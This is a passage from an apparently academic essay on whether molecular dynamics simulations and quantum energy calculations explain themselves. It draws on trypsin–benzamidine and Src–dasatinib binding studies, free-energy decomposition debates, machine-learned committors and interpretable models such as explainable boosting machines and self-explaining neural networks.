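*Changes in Protonation States of In-Pathway Residues can Alter Ligand Binding Pathways* describes a related change, to the protonation state of histidine 57. Histidine can hold a hydrogen on either of two nitrogen atoms, or on both, in which case it is positively charged. The researchers set histidine 57 to each of these three states, put four benzamidine molecules in the water 30 Å from aspartate 189, and waited for them to bind. According to the title, the choice of state can alter the binding route, which supports the idea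 that histidine 57 influences the path. Part of the explanation therefore depends on which state the modeller chose before starting the simulation.

Longer runs also changed the account. Buch and colleagues had started from trypsin in the shape it takes when benzamidine is bound, and had used weak springs to hold the parts of the protein more than 9 Å from the pocket. *Protein conformational plasticity and complex ligand-binding kinetics explored by atomistic simulations* (Plattner and Noé, 2015) used the same force field and molecules but about 150 microseconds of simulation, three times as much. It reused 491 of the original trajectories and added 52 runs of one or two microseconds each. These simulations showed that trypsin has seven long-lived shapes with different binding pockets and switches between them over tens of microseconds, which no 100-nanosecond run could have shown. The earlier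 account, in which the molecule enters a ready-made pocket, is a fair reading of the short runs, but it leaves out the slow changes in the pocket.

### From a free energy to a dissociation constant

Buch and colleagues calculated a standard free energy of binding of −5.2 ± 0.4 kcal/mol, against −6.2 from experiment. Chemists more often quote the dissociation constant, K_d, which is the concentration of free drug at which half of the protein molecules have a drug molecule bound. The two are related by

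K_d = (1 mole per litre) × exp(ΔG°/RT)

For the simulation, −5.2/0.592 is −8.78, and exp(−8.78) is 0.00015, so K_d is about 150 micromoles per litre, compared with 28 from the experimental value. An error of 1 kcal/mol therefore makes benzamidine appear to bind about five times more weakly than it does. The quoted uncertainty of 0.4 kcal/mol corresponds to only a factor of two in K_d, so running more simulations of the same kind would probably not remove the error. The cause could be the force field, or slow motions that all of the short runs missed.

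K_d can also be calculated by dividing the rate of unbinding by the rate of binding. From their Markov model, Buch and colleagues estimated an unbinding rate of 95,000 per second and a binding rate of 150 million per second at a concentration of one mole per litre. These rates give a K_d of about 630 micromoles per litre, four times the value from the free energy, although both values come from the same trajectories.

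The error more likely comes from the unbinding rate. The 2020 review gives a measured value of 600 ± 300 per second, so the model's estimate is about 160 times too high. None of the runs contained an unbinding event. In the model, unbinding takes about 12 microseconds on average, over a hundred times the length of a run, so the estimate has to come from many partial moves towards the exit. An expert can trust these simulations to show that benzamidine binds and roughly how strongly, but they are a poor guide to how long it stays bound.

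### Water in the pocket of Src kinase

Src kinase is an enzyme that takes part in cell signalling and is overactive in several cancers. In *How does a drug molecule find its target binding site?*, Shan, Kim and colleagues (2011) placed either the leukaemia drug dasatinib or a smaller inhibitor, PP1, at a random position in a simulated box with Src and let the molecule move without guidance. In several runs, the molecule settled in the correct pocket, in a position virtually identical to the one in the crystal structure.

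Dasatinib bound in one of four long runs, after 2.3 microseconds, and PP1 in three of seven, after 0.6, 1.9 and 15.1 microseconds. Dasatinib's one success is enough to show that the force field leads it to the right place, since arriving there by chance would be a remarkable coincidence, but it is not enough to measure a rate. The estimates based on that single event are about 2 million per second at one mole per litre, as quoted by Mondal and colleagues, and 4.3 million in the 2020 review.

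Shan and colleagues also noticed that a layer of water remained between the drug and the pocket until just before binding. Mondal and colleagues asked whether this water was what delayed dasatinib. They used a spring to hold the drug at a series of distances from the pocket, 0.5 Å apart, instead of waiting for it to arrive. They then calculated the free energy along this path. It barely changed until the centres of drug and pocket were 9.5 Å apart. Between 9.5 and 7.5 Å, dasatinib had to cross a barrier of just over 4 kcal/mol. At 300 K, the system is about 800 times less likely to be at the top of such a barrier than at its foot.

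Over the same 2 Å, the number of water molecules in the pocket fell from three to zero. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since other things also change as a drug squeezes into a protein. So the group did three further calculations:

- They removed the last three water molecules from a pocket with no drug nearby. This cost about 3.7 kcal/mol, nearly the whole barrier.
- They fixed the atoms of the pocket in place and repeated the approach. A similar barrier appeared, so it does not come from the pocket changing shape.
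- They replaced the water molecules with a continuous medium that has water's average electrical properties. The barrier vanished, while the drug's final position stayed essentially the same.

Of these, the test with the fixed pocket seems the best controlled, because it changes only one thing. Switching to a continuous medium changes the energetics everywhere, and it also made dasatinib bind too strongly. But together the tests make a good case that dasatinib pauses outside the pocket because it has to push out the last few water molecules. A chemist who gives this explanation can point to a calculation that would have come out differently if it were false.

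That claim is still about simulated water. *Thermodynamic Data Remain a Hot Tip for Decoding Binding Affinity* (2026) warns that standard force fields may not describe water in protein pockets reliably. One reason is that they use fixed partial charges, although a water molecule's charge distribution changes with its surroundings.

A simulation can also show that an expert's expectation is wrong. The 2020 review describes runs in which drugs bound to beta-adrenergic receptors, proteins in the cell membrane that respond to adrenaline. To reach the binding pocket, the drug enters an outer chamber and then squeezes through a narrow gap, deforming the protein. The highest barrier was at the entrance to the outer chamber, apparently because the drug has to shed nearly all of its surrounding water there. Most chemists would probably expect the main obstacle to be the gap.

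Dasatinib leaves Src too slowly to simulate directly. In *How and when does an anticancer drug leave its binding site?*, Tiwary, Mondal and Berne (2017) sped the process up with metadynamics, which adds small amounts of artificial energy to push the system out of states it has already visited, and then corrected the timescale for the speed-up. In 12 runs, the drug stayed bound for an average of 21 ± 10 seconds, compared with 18 to 900 seconds in experiments. Before the drug left, water always got between a lysine and a glutamate, two oppositely charged amino acids that normally hold each other. This opened space for more water to enter and loosen the drug.

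Tiwary and colleagues call this water a molecular switch that controls unbinding. The order of events supports this claim, and a second force field gave qualitatively similar results. But some caution is needed because they pushed on two collective variables, the drug's distance and the amount of water in the pocket, which made water more likely to move. A direct test would be to hold the lysine and glutamate together and see whether dasatinib stays longer.

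An expert can also test an explanation by leaving out detail. *Protein–ligand binding with the coarse-grained Martini model* repeated the dasatinib simulation with beads that each stand for a group of atoms. The drug rarely entered the pocket the wrong way round. This suggests that the drug's orientation does not depend on the exact geometry of individual hydrogen bonds, though a chemist looking at the atomic version might well have thought it did.

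Laboratory experiments gave the best evidence that experts can learn something true from these trajectories. In *Validation of an Allosteric Binding Site of Src Kinase*, Mingione, Foda and colleagues (2022) reexamined the PP1 runs and found three places on Src where the molecule had paused on its way to the pocket. Two were known allosteric sites, places away from the main pocket where a bound molecule can change the enzyme's activity. The third was new. They searched for compounds that might fit it, and experiments confirmed that one inhibits Src through that site.

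Not every place where a drug lingers has such a role. According to *On identifying collective displacements in apo-proteins that reveal eventual binding pathways*, the drugs in Shan and colleagues' simulations regularly visited the myristoyl site, which drugs target in a related kinase. But *The allosteric landscape of the Src kinase* (2026), which mapped the effects of mutations across the enzyme, found little evidence that the corresponding pocket regulates Src. The trajectory shows where a molecule lingers, but experiments are needed to determine whether that matters to the enzyme.

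### A single-point quantum energy

The other example of a self-explaining model in *Explaining Predictions* is a single-point quantum energy calculation, which involves no motion at all. It keeps the atomic nuclei in one arrangement and finds the energy of the electrons around them by solving an approximate form of Schrödinger's equation:

Hψ = Eψ

Here ψ describes the state of all the electrons and E is their energy. H stands for the contributions to that energy from the electrons' motion, their attraction to the nuclei and their repulsion from each other. The calculation needs no springs or partial charges for the atoms, but it can supply them, as it did for the benzamidine force field.

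A single energy explains very little. An expert learns more by comparing energies, for example of a drug and a protein together and apart:

E(interaction) = E(drug with protein) − E(drug alone) − E(protein alone)

The calculation also shows where the electrons are, and therefore which parts of a molecule are positive or negative. *Investigating Paracetamol's Role as a Potential Treatment for Parkinson's Disease* used quantum calculations to find the free energy of stripping 11 water molecules from dopamine and related compounds. The free energy was positive for the charged molecules, so water stays bound to them, and negative for the neutral ones. The maps of electric potential explain this difference, because water molecules are positive at one end and negative at the other and so are attracted to charged molecules.

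Comparisons also work for larger systems. *Prediction of Binding Pose and Affinity of Nelfinavir* compared four possible positions of an HIV drug in an enzyme of the virus that causes COVID-19, using a method that divides the protein into fragments and calculates their interactions quantum mechanically. In two of the positions, the drug interacted much more strongly with the protein, but the energy penalty for losing contact with water was also larger, at about 120 kcal/mol compared with about 60 in the other two.

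The paper's explanation is that the tighter positions squeeze water out of the binding site. On average, there are 21 and 22 water molecules near the drug in the tight positions and 26 and 31 in the loose ones, which supports this explanation. The counts fluctuate by 7 to 10, though, so they are weaker support than the energies.

A chemist can use single-point energies to work out which of several arrangements is most stable and why. These energies don't account for temperature or time, so they can't show whether a drug would reach that arrangement or how much of the time it would stay there.

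### Whether the two examples explain themselves

Both examples clearly meet the condition about features, one of the four for a self-explaining model. Their inputs are atoms, positions and charges, which mean the same to a chemist as they do in the formula.

They also meet the condition about background theory, perhaps too easily, because part of that theory is already in the model. A chemist who concludes that opposite charges hold benzamidine in place is partly restating the force field's electrostatic term. The dead-end site on trypsin and the water barrier on Src are more informative because nobody wrote them into the force field.

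Following the steps is harder. Anyone with a calculator can check one Verlet step for one atom, and the separate terms of the force field make the model modular in Murdoch and colleagues' sense. But no one can follow 25 million steps for 35,060 atoms, and Plattner and Noé saved the positions only every 100 picoseconds, or once every 25,000 steps. The expert instead follows a handful of collective variables. In the quantum case, an expert can understand every part of the equation but cannot trace how the interactions of thousands of electrons produce one energy.

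The remaining condition is that the account should be the calculation itself. The forces and the trajectory meet this condition, but the sentence "benzamidine rolls across the surface and enters from the site near the pocket" does not, because Buch and colleagues arrived at it by choosing coordinates, fitting a Markov model to the trajectories and looking at selected frames. That process is much closer to post hoc explanation than reading the terms of the solubility equation is, and it can fail in the same way, by poorly matching the simulation it describes.

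Similarly, in the quantum example, the calculation gives the total energy directly, but the charge on each atom depends on which scheme the chemist uses to divide the electrons among the atoms.

A simulation gives people an unusually good way to check such an account. They can change an opaque model's inputs and see what happens to its output, but in a simulation they can change the things the explanation mentions, such as a charge, a water molecule or the stiffness of a pocket. When Mondal and colleagues held the pocket fixed and the barrier remained, they ruled out a specific physical cause within their model.

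## Where a physics simulation stops explaining itself

When Mondal and colleagues froze the pocket of Src, they already had a suspected cause to test and a free energy curve to compare. The trajectory includes neither, so an expert has to supply both, and it isn't obvious how much of the resulting explanation comes from the simulation itself.

### Known laws, unexpected behaviour

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if that person does not know every part of it that matters for knowing its result. The process is essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible to know all those parts. Humphreys considers most simulations essentially opaque because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or team to reproduce. One of the 100-nanosecond trypsin runs moved 35,060 atoms 25 million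 times. Checking those moves at one atom per second would take a person about 28,000 years.

A molecular dynamics simulation is therefore an opaque model. Philosophers and practitioners now accept that simulations are opaque in Humphreys' sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026). San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which seems right, since a person could check a simulation of three atoms for ten steps, though it would be tedious.

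Someone who could read every step of a simulation would still have trouble understanding it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce only a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise turbulence, entropy or temperature in it. Temperature is the easy case, because physicists have a formula that gets it from the average kinetic energy of the molecules. But that formula comes from statistical mechanics, so a reader who had only the force field and the trajectory would have to invent it.

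Gambhir and colleagues make the same point about physics more generally. They regard simulations built on first principles as highly explainable, but say the large-scale phenomena that emerge from them are often still difficult to explain. Their examples are the shapes of galaxies and the formation of hadrons, the family of particles that includes the proton. Physicists often need a further theory, written in terms of the larger objects, to explain these phenomena. An expert can therefore fully explain the forces in a simulation without being able to explain the phenomenon it was run to study.

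In a 1990 molecular dynamics study, Uzi Landman's group simulated a nickel tip approaching a sheet of gold, and gold atoms jumped from the sheet to the tip. When the researchers withdrew the tip, it pulled out a wire of gold about a nanometre wide. Landman said this amazed the group, because "gold is not supposed to do this". Some years later, experiments with an atomic force microscope confirmed the prediction.

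Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, uses this case to argue that knowing the laws is not enough, because people who knew the laws in the program well did not expect the wire those laws produced. Lenhard calls the obstacle a complexity barrier and contrasts the case with Richard Feynman's test, under which you understand an equation if you can work out what its solutions are like without solving it. By that test, Landman's group did not understand their own equations as applied to gold.

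Lenhard thinks that simulations offer a different kind of understanding, the ability to control what happens. In another of Landman's studies, two surfaces slid past each other with a lubricant in the tiny gap between them. The lubricant's long molecules formed ordered layers, and friction rose. When the researchers made the gap oscillate slightly, the layers broke up and friction fell. Lenhard considers this a design rule that is useful for building devices but falls short of an explanation from theory.

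That may understate what the lubricant study explains. "Friction rises because the molecules line up" is a causal explanation, and when the researchers used oscillation to disrupt the alignment, friction fell. Oscillation could also lower friction in other ways, so the test isn't conclusive, but the same kind of evidence supports the water barrier on Src. The gold wire, as Lenhard describes it, is a clearer case of prediction without explanation.

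### Any step, but not every step

Humphreys argued in an earlier book that people understand a traditional model by breaking it into modular steps, each acceptable by itself and in combination with the others, and that the opacity of simulations can prevent this understanding. Lenhard replies that simulation programs are highly modular, so people can probably break them into steps too. But modellers tune a simulation's parameters jointly and accept the whole if it gives a reasonable description of, for example, nickel touching gold, rather than accepting it step by step.

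Defenders of the standard example can go further than Lenhard does. Nobody can inspect every step of a simulation, but a chemist can stop the trypsin run at any frame and print the force on any atom, separated into springs, contacts and charges. The list is exact, and each entry has a physical meaning. Someone can also stop a neural network partway through a calculation, but the numbers there usually don't correspond to anything a chemist can name. In the simulation, a chemist can also change any force on the list and continue the run, which is how experts test their explanations.

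This reply works well for local questions, such as why a particular hydrogen bond broke at a particular moment. It helps much less with the gold wire, which results from a very large number of small moves, no single one of which is responsible for it. Altering the simulation does work at the larger scale, but the expert first has to think of something to alter. The difficulty is an example of what the philosopher Mark Bedau calls weak emergence, in which the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts but can be found only by running the process.

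### Free energies do not split into shares

An expert who has identified the right causes may still want to know how much each contributes, for example how much of a drug's binding is due to electric charge and how much to close contact. In a single frame, this has an exact answer because the force field is a sum of terms. But binding depends on free energy, which does not add up in the same way.

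If a change adds an energy ΔU to a system, the free energy of the change is

ΔF = −kT ln⟨exp(−ΔU/kT)⟩

The angle brackets mean an average over the states of the original system. kT is the RT from the binding calculations, expressed per molecule instead of per mole.

Suppose a system has two equally likely states, and we add two energy terms, A and B. A raises the energy of only the second state, by 2 kT, and B raises the energy of only the first, by the same amount. Together they raise the energy of both states by 2 kT, so the free energy of adding both terms is exactly 2 kT.

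With A alone added, the average of exp(−ΔU/kT) is ½(1 + e⁻²), or 0.568, and minus its logarithm is 0.57. A alone therefore raises the free energy by 0.57 kT, because the system can largely avoid the energy penalty by staying in the first state. By symmetry, B alone also raises it by 0.57 kT. The two separate increases sum to 1.13 kT, which is 0.87 kT less than the increase when both terms are added. That difference belongs to neither term and arises because the system cannot avoid both penalties at once.

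A modeller can get shares that do add up to 2 kT by adding the terms along a definite path, but the shares then depend on the path:

| Path | Share of A (kT) | Share of B (kT) | Total (kT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.57 | 1.43 | 2 |
| B first, then A | 1.43 | 0.57 | 2 |
| Both together, in small equal steps | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, B adds a lot of energy because A already keeps the system in the first state 88% of the time, where B adds 2 kT. All three rows are exact calculations on the same system.

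Mark and van Gunsteren argued in 1994 that this undermines a common way of explaining simulations, which is to calculate how much each amino acid or type of force contributes to a free energy. They restated the case in *Validation of molecular dynamics simulation* (van Gunsteren and Mark, 1998). Their series expansion of the formula above contains the two separate free energies plus a term that depends on how the two energies vary together, so the shares add up only if the energies are uncorrelated. In the example, this leading correction is 1 kT, close to the missing 0.87. For a set of related phenols in water, they report correlations of up to 50% and conclude that the decomposition appears to be invalid for many systems of interest.

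Boresch and Karplus (1995), in *The Meaning of Component Analysis*, accept that the shares depend on the path and need careful handling, but they see the dependence as useful to researchers. Switching all the terms on linearly and together, as in the last row of the table, treats them symmetrically, and choosing other paths lets a researcher study other processes. They illustrate this by reinterpreting Mark and van Gunsteren's own simulation of the protein azurin and a mutant of it. *Free energy simulations* (1994), which examines the change of a chloride ion into bromide, also defends the shares as meaningful despite this dependence.

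Calculations on small molecules show that the problem arises in practice. *Path dependence of free energy components in thermodynamic integration* (Zacharias and Straatsma, 1995) compared ethanol and ethane in water and found that the split between force field terms was not unique. *When Are Free-Energy Components Meaningful* (Smith and van Gunsteren, 1994) proposed a way to estimate when a split is meaningful. In its test on two phenols, the van der Waals and electrostatic terms were strongly coupled, which suggests that their relative shares depend on the path.

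The two sides seem to agree on the mathematics, but they disagree about whether a number that depends on the path should be called a contribution. Boresch and Karplus are right that the number means something once the path is stated. But an expert who says "charge contributes 60% of the binding" rarely states the path, and without it the claim has no definite meaning.

It is safer to ask what would happen if a term were absent, because that question has one answer. In the example, removing A or B alone from the full system lowers the free energy by 1.43 kT. These two answers add up to 2.87 kT, so they are not shares either. Similarly, for dasatinib, clearing the last water from Src's pocket required free energy equal to about 90% of the barrier, but it doesn't follow that water causes 90% of the barrier and something else causes the rest.

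Post hoc explanation of neural networks runs into the same difficulty. Shapley values handle it by averaging a feature's share over every possible order, which would give 1 kT each here. This averaging is a reasonable convention, but the General Solubility Equation doesn't require a convention at all because its terms add.

### Machine learning between the expert and the trajectory

The binding studies used collective variables that a chemist would think of, namely distances and angles. For many processes, nobody knows which collective variables matter, so researchers increasingly train a model to find them. The expert then interprets the simulation using a second model, which may itself need explaining.

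In *Machine-guided path sampling to discover mechanisms of molecular self-organization*, Jung, Covino and colleagues (2023) started from a quantity called the committor. For a process with two end states, such as a pair of ions being bound or apart, the committor is the probability p that a simulation started from a given arrangement will reach the second state before the first. They compared it to the probability that black will win from a given chess position. If p is ½, the arrangement is at the tipping point between the two states.

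To learn the committor for lithium and chloride ions in water, the researchers gave a neural network the distance between the ions and 220 measures of how the surrounding water molecules were arranged. The network computes a number q from these inputs, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻q). Their algorithm repeats a cycle:

1. It picks an arrangement and runs the simulation both forwards and backwards in time from there.
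2. If the two runs end in different states, they join up into a complete transition. The chance of this is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at the tipping point but only 18% where p is 0.9.
3. It compares the number of transitions with the number that the network predicted, and retrains the network if the prediction was poor.
4. It uses the network to pick further arrangements near the tipping point, where transitions are most likely.

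This was about ten times faster than the usual method of sampling transitions. To check the network's predictions, Jung and colleagues ran 500 simulations from each of 1,000 arrangements that it had not been trained on. The proportion that ended with the ions apart agreed with the predictions.

The researchers now had an accurate but opaque model of the simulation. They then used post hoc explanation to find which inputs mattered most, and gave those inputs to symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit data. For six pairs of ions, from lithium chloride to caesium iodide, the search produced one formula with three parts. The first is the distance between the ions minus a scaled ion size. The second describes the water closest to the positive ion, with an adjustment for ion size, and the third describes water farther out. The formula makes chemical sense because the water next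 to the positive ion has to open up before the negative ion can get in.

The water terms are necessary. The 2021 preprint *Autonomous artificial intelligence discovers mechanisms of molecular self-organization in virtual experiments* also tested a formula for lithium chloride that used only the distance between the ions, the standard choice. That formula worked when the ions were far apart but failed when they were nearly bound. A formula that added three water measures was accurate at all distances. An expert following convention would therefore have explained the last stage of binding with a variable that doesn't predict it.

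The formula is more trustworthy than many post hoc explanations because the search fits its formulas to the outcomes of the simulations themselves and uses the network only to choose the inputs. If the network were wrong about p, the formula would not necessarily have the same error. The researchers also tested the formula against new simulations.

The input that most affects a network's predictions can still be a poor guide to the mechanism. The preprint describes two copies of a membrane protein, Mga2, pairing up. The researchers shuffled each input in turn to see how much worse the network's predictions became, and the total number of contacts between the copies mattered most. Yet no formula based on that number alone could reproduce the committor. They suspect that the network used it only to tell whether the proteins were close to paired or close to separate. An accurate formula needed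 just two specific contacts, at positions 9 and 22, and it showed that pairing can start from either the top or the bottom. The researchers discovered the problem only because they tried to build a formula from the highest-scoring input.

People also decide what the network can find by choosing its inputs. For crystals of methane and water, the inputs were temperature and 22 features that specialists already used to describe the process. From these, the method picked out temperature, the amount of water on the crystal's surface, and the number of water cages of a certain shape, all of which play a role in the classical theory of how crystals start to form. Jung and colleagues present this as a data-driven discovery. The result is reassuring, but with those inputs the network could hardly have found a mechanism in unfamiliar terms.

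Mehdi and Tiwary (2024), in *Thermodynamics-inspired explanations of artificial intelligence*, explain a different kind of network, one that sorts the frames of a trajectory into a few long-lived states. To explain how it classifies one frame, their method fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs for thousands of slightly altered copies, much as Wellawatte and colleagues did for solubility. It tries sums with one feature, then two, and so on, and scores each sum by

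ζ = U + θS

U, the unfaithfulness, is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between the sum and the network's output. S, the interpretation entropy, measures how evenly the weight is spread over the features, from 0 if a single feature has all of it to 1 if every feature has the same amount. θ sets how much simplicity counts, and corresponds to temperature in the thermodynamic formula that inspired the method. The best explanation has the lowest ζ.

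Suppose there are only two features. A sum that uses one of them has U = 0.20 and S = 0. A sum that uses both, with 90% of the weight on the first, has U = 0.05 and S = 0.47. If θ is 0.2, the scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the second feature is worth including. If θ is 0.5, they are 0.20 and 0.29, so it isn't. The method avoids choosing θ arbitrarily by selecting the explanation that stays best over the widest range of θ.

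Mehdi and Tiwary tested this on alanine dipeptide, a standard small test molecule for simulations. They gave the network the sines and cosines of four twist angles, and it identified three states. They then explained its output for 713 arrangements of the molecule, some of them near a boundary between states. Different angles mattered in different regions. For example, the network's assignment of states changes rapidly where the angle φ is near zero, and φ was the dominant feature in the explanations there. At the boundary between two of the states, the method identified another angle that earlier researchers had reported as relevant. Mehdi and Tiwary conclude that the network worked for the correct reasons and can be trusted.

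For alanine dipeptide that seems fair, because chemists knew the answer. They would not know it for a large protein, where a low U would show only that the explanation matches the network. S is also limited because it depends only on the weights, so a sum dominated by one meaningless feature scores as well as one dominated by a familiar distance.

*Linking information entropy to atomistic thermodynamics by dynamically coarse-graining graph latent representations* (November 2026) introduces EntroVAMP, a method whose results can be checked without relying on an expert to recognise them. It groups the arrangements in a trajectory into states without any hand-chosen collective variable, using the internal representation of a neural network that describes atoms and how the arrangements change over time. If the states are physically real, they should give the right entropy. For silver iodide, they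 reproduced the entropy change that laboratories measure when the crystal changes form, although nobody had fitted the method to entropy data. They also gave the observed order of crystal forms for a compound of lithium, phosphorus and sulphur. Agreement on entropy is better evidence that the states exist than a plausible-looking picture, though it doesn't tell a chemist what each state is.

### Explaining the simulation and explaining nature

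All of these methods explain what happens in a simulation, which may differ from what happens in a test tube. An explanation can therefore be correct about the simulation but wrong about nature.

Van Gunsteren and Mark describe a simulation of salt water with 40 sodium and 40 chloride ions. To save time, it left out all forces between particles more than 1.5 nanometres apart. The chloride ions gathered just beyond that distance from one another. An expert could explain this, since two chloride ions in the simulation repel each other within the limit and exert no force on each other beyond it. But real salt water has no such limit. When the modellers added an approximate force from the medium beyond 1.5 nanometres, the pattern disappeared within 50 picoseconds.

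A surprising result such as the gold wire may therefore be a discovery or a mistake. Van Gunsteren and Mark list five kinds of mistake to rule out first: an unsuitable model, an inadequate force field, too little sampling, a bug in the software, and incorrect use of the software. Sampling errors are easy to overlook because a fast event can also be rare. A ring-shaped side chain inside a protein flips in picoseconds but may flip only about once a microsecond, so a run of a few nanoseconds would probably show no flips.

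A simulation can agree with experiment even if its explanation is wrong, because errors can cancel and some measurements barely depend on what is being explained. Van Gunsteren and Mark describe simulations of a peptide of seven amino acids in methanol. At room temperature it curled into a helix, and at 400 K it stretched out. Both simulations matched a set of magnetic resonance measurements about equally well, so the match could not show which shape was right.

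Some philosophers argue that scientists can trust a simulation without knowing how it works inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this view, computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek proposed in 2018. It holds that people are justified in believing the results of a process if it usually gives correct results and competent people built and tested it. A critic, Ramón Alvarado, objects that people also need to know how an instrument fails, which requires knowing something about how it works inside. Even if reliabilism is right, it provides a justification in White's sense, a reason to believe the output, but doesn't explain the output.

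The microscope experiments on gold confirmed that such wires form, which is a reason to trust the simulation's results for gold and nickel. Confirming an explanation of why the wires form would take a further experiment that tests the proposed cause.

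## Learned models built to explain themselves

A molecular dynamics simulation starts from force laws that chemists already know. For most prediction tasks, the law is unknown, so a model has to learn the relationship from data, and its designers can only restrict the form of what it learns. Some designs restrict the whole calculation to a form that people can read. Others use a neural network for most of the calculation and make only the last step readable, so how well people can understand a prediction depends heavily on what the network passes to that step.

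### Sums of curves

A generalised additive model, a type that Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, replaces each weight in a weighted sum with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and fᵢ is the curve for feature i. The function g puts the outcome on a scale where contributions add up. For a probability p, g is usually log(p/(1 − p)), so a contribution of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds.

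The 2015 pneumonia model had this form, plus some terms for pairs of features. The standard version today is the explainable boosting machine. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it is trained. The algorithm takes one feature at a time, fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors using only that feature, and adds the result to the feature's curve. It cycles through all the features many times. It also looks for pairs of features whose joint effect the curves miss and gives each such pair its own term. Finally, it averages several models trained on different samples of the data. The finished model is a set of lookup tables, and a prediction is the sum of one entry from each.

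The curves explain the whole model and the table entries explain a single prediction, both exactly. The design fails when the outcome depends on a combination of three or more features. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one or all three of its switches are on, and all settings are equally common. Knowing the state of one or two switches doesn't help predict the alarm, so every curve and pair term is flat, and the model predicts 50% every time. Explainable boosting machines can include three-way terms, but the standard software doesn't plot them in its overview of the model.

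Exact explanations can also differ between equally good models. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained one of these machines on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then searched for settings that also narrowed the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, and its average contribution fell from 0.44 to 0.14, while the AUC hardly changed (0.929 to 0.928). They conclude that the second model relies less on sex. It may also have shifted part of the effect onto features such as occupation or marital status, which can't be detected from the score for sex alone.

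Liyanage and Thayasivam treat the explainable boosting machine, an additive model, as the state of the art among transparent models for tabular data. Researchers are also extending additive models to other kinds of data. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) applies them to hypergraphs, in which one link can join many items, as a chemical reaction joins several molecules. One variant of its model is an exact sum of contributions from the links, so a tester can delete one contribution without changing the others. Another variant weights each item's neighbours, and a tester who deletes a neighbour has to rescale the remaining weights, so a neighbour's weight is not simply its separate contribution.

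### Sparse trees and rule lists

A decision tree becomes hard to read as it grows, so methods for sparse trees charge for size. They look for the tree with the lowest

cost = share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of end points

With λ = 0.01, an extra end point has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth adding. A tree with 8 end points and 20% errors scores 0.28, so it is preferred to one with 20 end points and 12% errors, which scores 0.32. Older algorithms choose the best question at each step and never change it later. Newer ones search over whole trees and discard a large group at once when no tree in it could be better than the best found so far.

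A rule list is a decision tree with a single long branch. It checks conditions in order and makes the prediction attached to the first one that holds. That rule is the explanation of the prediction. A short list can be harder to understand than it looks, because each rule covers only the cases that no earlier rule covered. If the tenth rule is "otherwise, if over 70, high risk", the reader has to keep nine exceptions in mind to understand it.

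The more serious limit is that trees and rules need features that already mean something. A rule about whether one pixel in a photograph is dark, for example, would be exact but useless. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary decision trees don't fit into the gradient-based training that neural networks use, so a tree can't learn together with a network that extracts features for it. Small trees are still used as a reference for tabular data, as in the 2026 comparison *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*.

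### Self-explaining neural networks

Most designs for images, text and molecules therefore keep a neural network and add a readable final step. Designers often describe the result as inherently interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that people should check this claim before they rely on it. Checking it is trivial for a weighted sum but difficult for a network.

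Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from the weighted sum and let its weights vary with the input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in the input x, and θᵢ(x) is the concept's relevance score, which a neural network computes afresh for every input. The concepts can be the raw features or something the model learns, and there should be few of them. The explanation is the list of concept values and scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three criteria for it:

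- Explicitness: people can understand the explanation immediately.
- Faithfulness: the scores indicate how much each concept really matters.
- Stability: similar inputs get similar explanations.

The formula by itself explains nothing, because any function g(x), however opaque, can be written in that form. If the concepts are the raw features, θ₁(x) = g(x)/x₁, and all the other scores are zero, then the sum equals g(x) wherever x₁ is not zero.

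For example, let g(x) = x₂². At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the output is 9, and the scores are θ₁ = 9 and θ₂ = 0. According to this explanation, the whole output comes from x₁, which has no effect on it.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that the unconstrained form is no more interpretable than any deep network, and they rely on a penalty to fix this. In the example, θ₁ is 45 when x₁ is 0.2 and 90 when x₁ is 0.1, although the output is 9 both times. The penalty discourages such jumps by pushing the scores towards the slopes of the function. With raw features as concepts, it is

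penalty = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times this penalty. At the point above, the slopes are 0 and 6. The misleading scores (9, 0) have a penalty of 10.8. The scores (0, 3) also give an output of 9 but credit the right feature, and their penalty is only 3.

So the penalty favours the better explanation. But with raw features and no constant term, it can be zero everywhere only if doubling all the inputs doubles the output, so a strong penalty limits what the model can learn. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one tried. On two smaller datasets, some penalty often improved accuracy.

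There is good evidence that the model's explanations are stable. When the researchers added a little noise to an image of a digit, an ordinary network's prediction barely changed, but the post hoc explanations of it changed considerably. Explanations from their self-explaining model were much more stable across several datasets.

The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. The researchers removed each concept by setting its score θᵢ to zero, then checked whether the prediction fell most for the concepts with the highest scores. The misleading explanation of x₂² would pass this test, since setting θ₁ to zero takes the output from 9 to 0. A tester would detect the problem only by changing x₁ itself and seeing that the output stays the same.

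The model also doesn't explain why the network gave a concept a particular score. When the model learns its own concepts, a reader has to work out what they represent from example images. One concept learned from images of digits seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, but that is the reader's interpretation.

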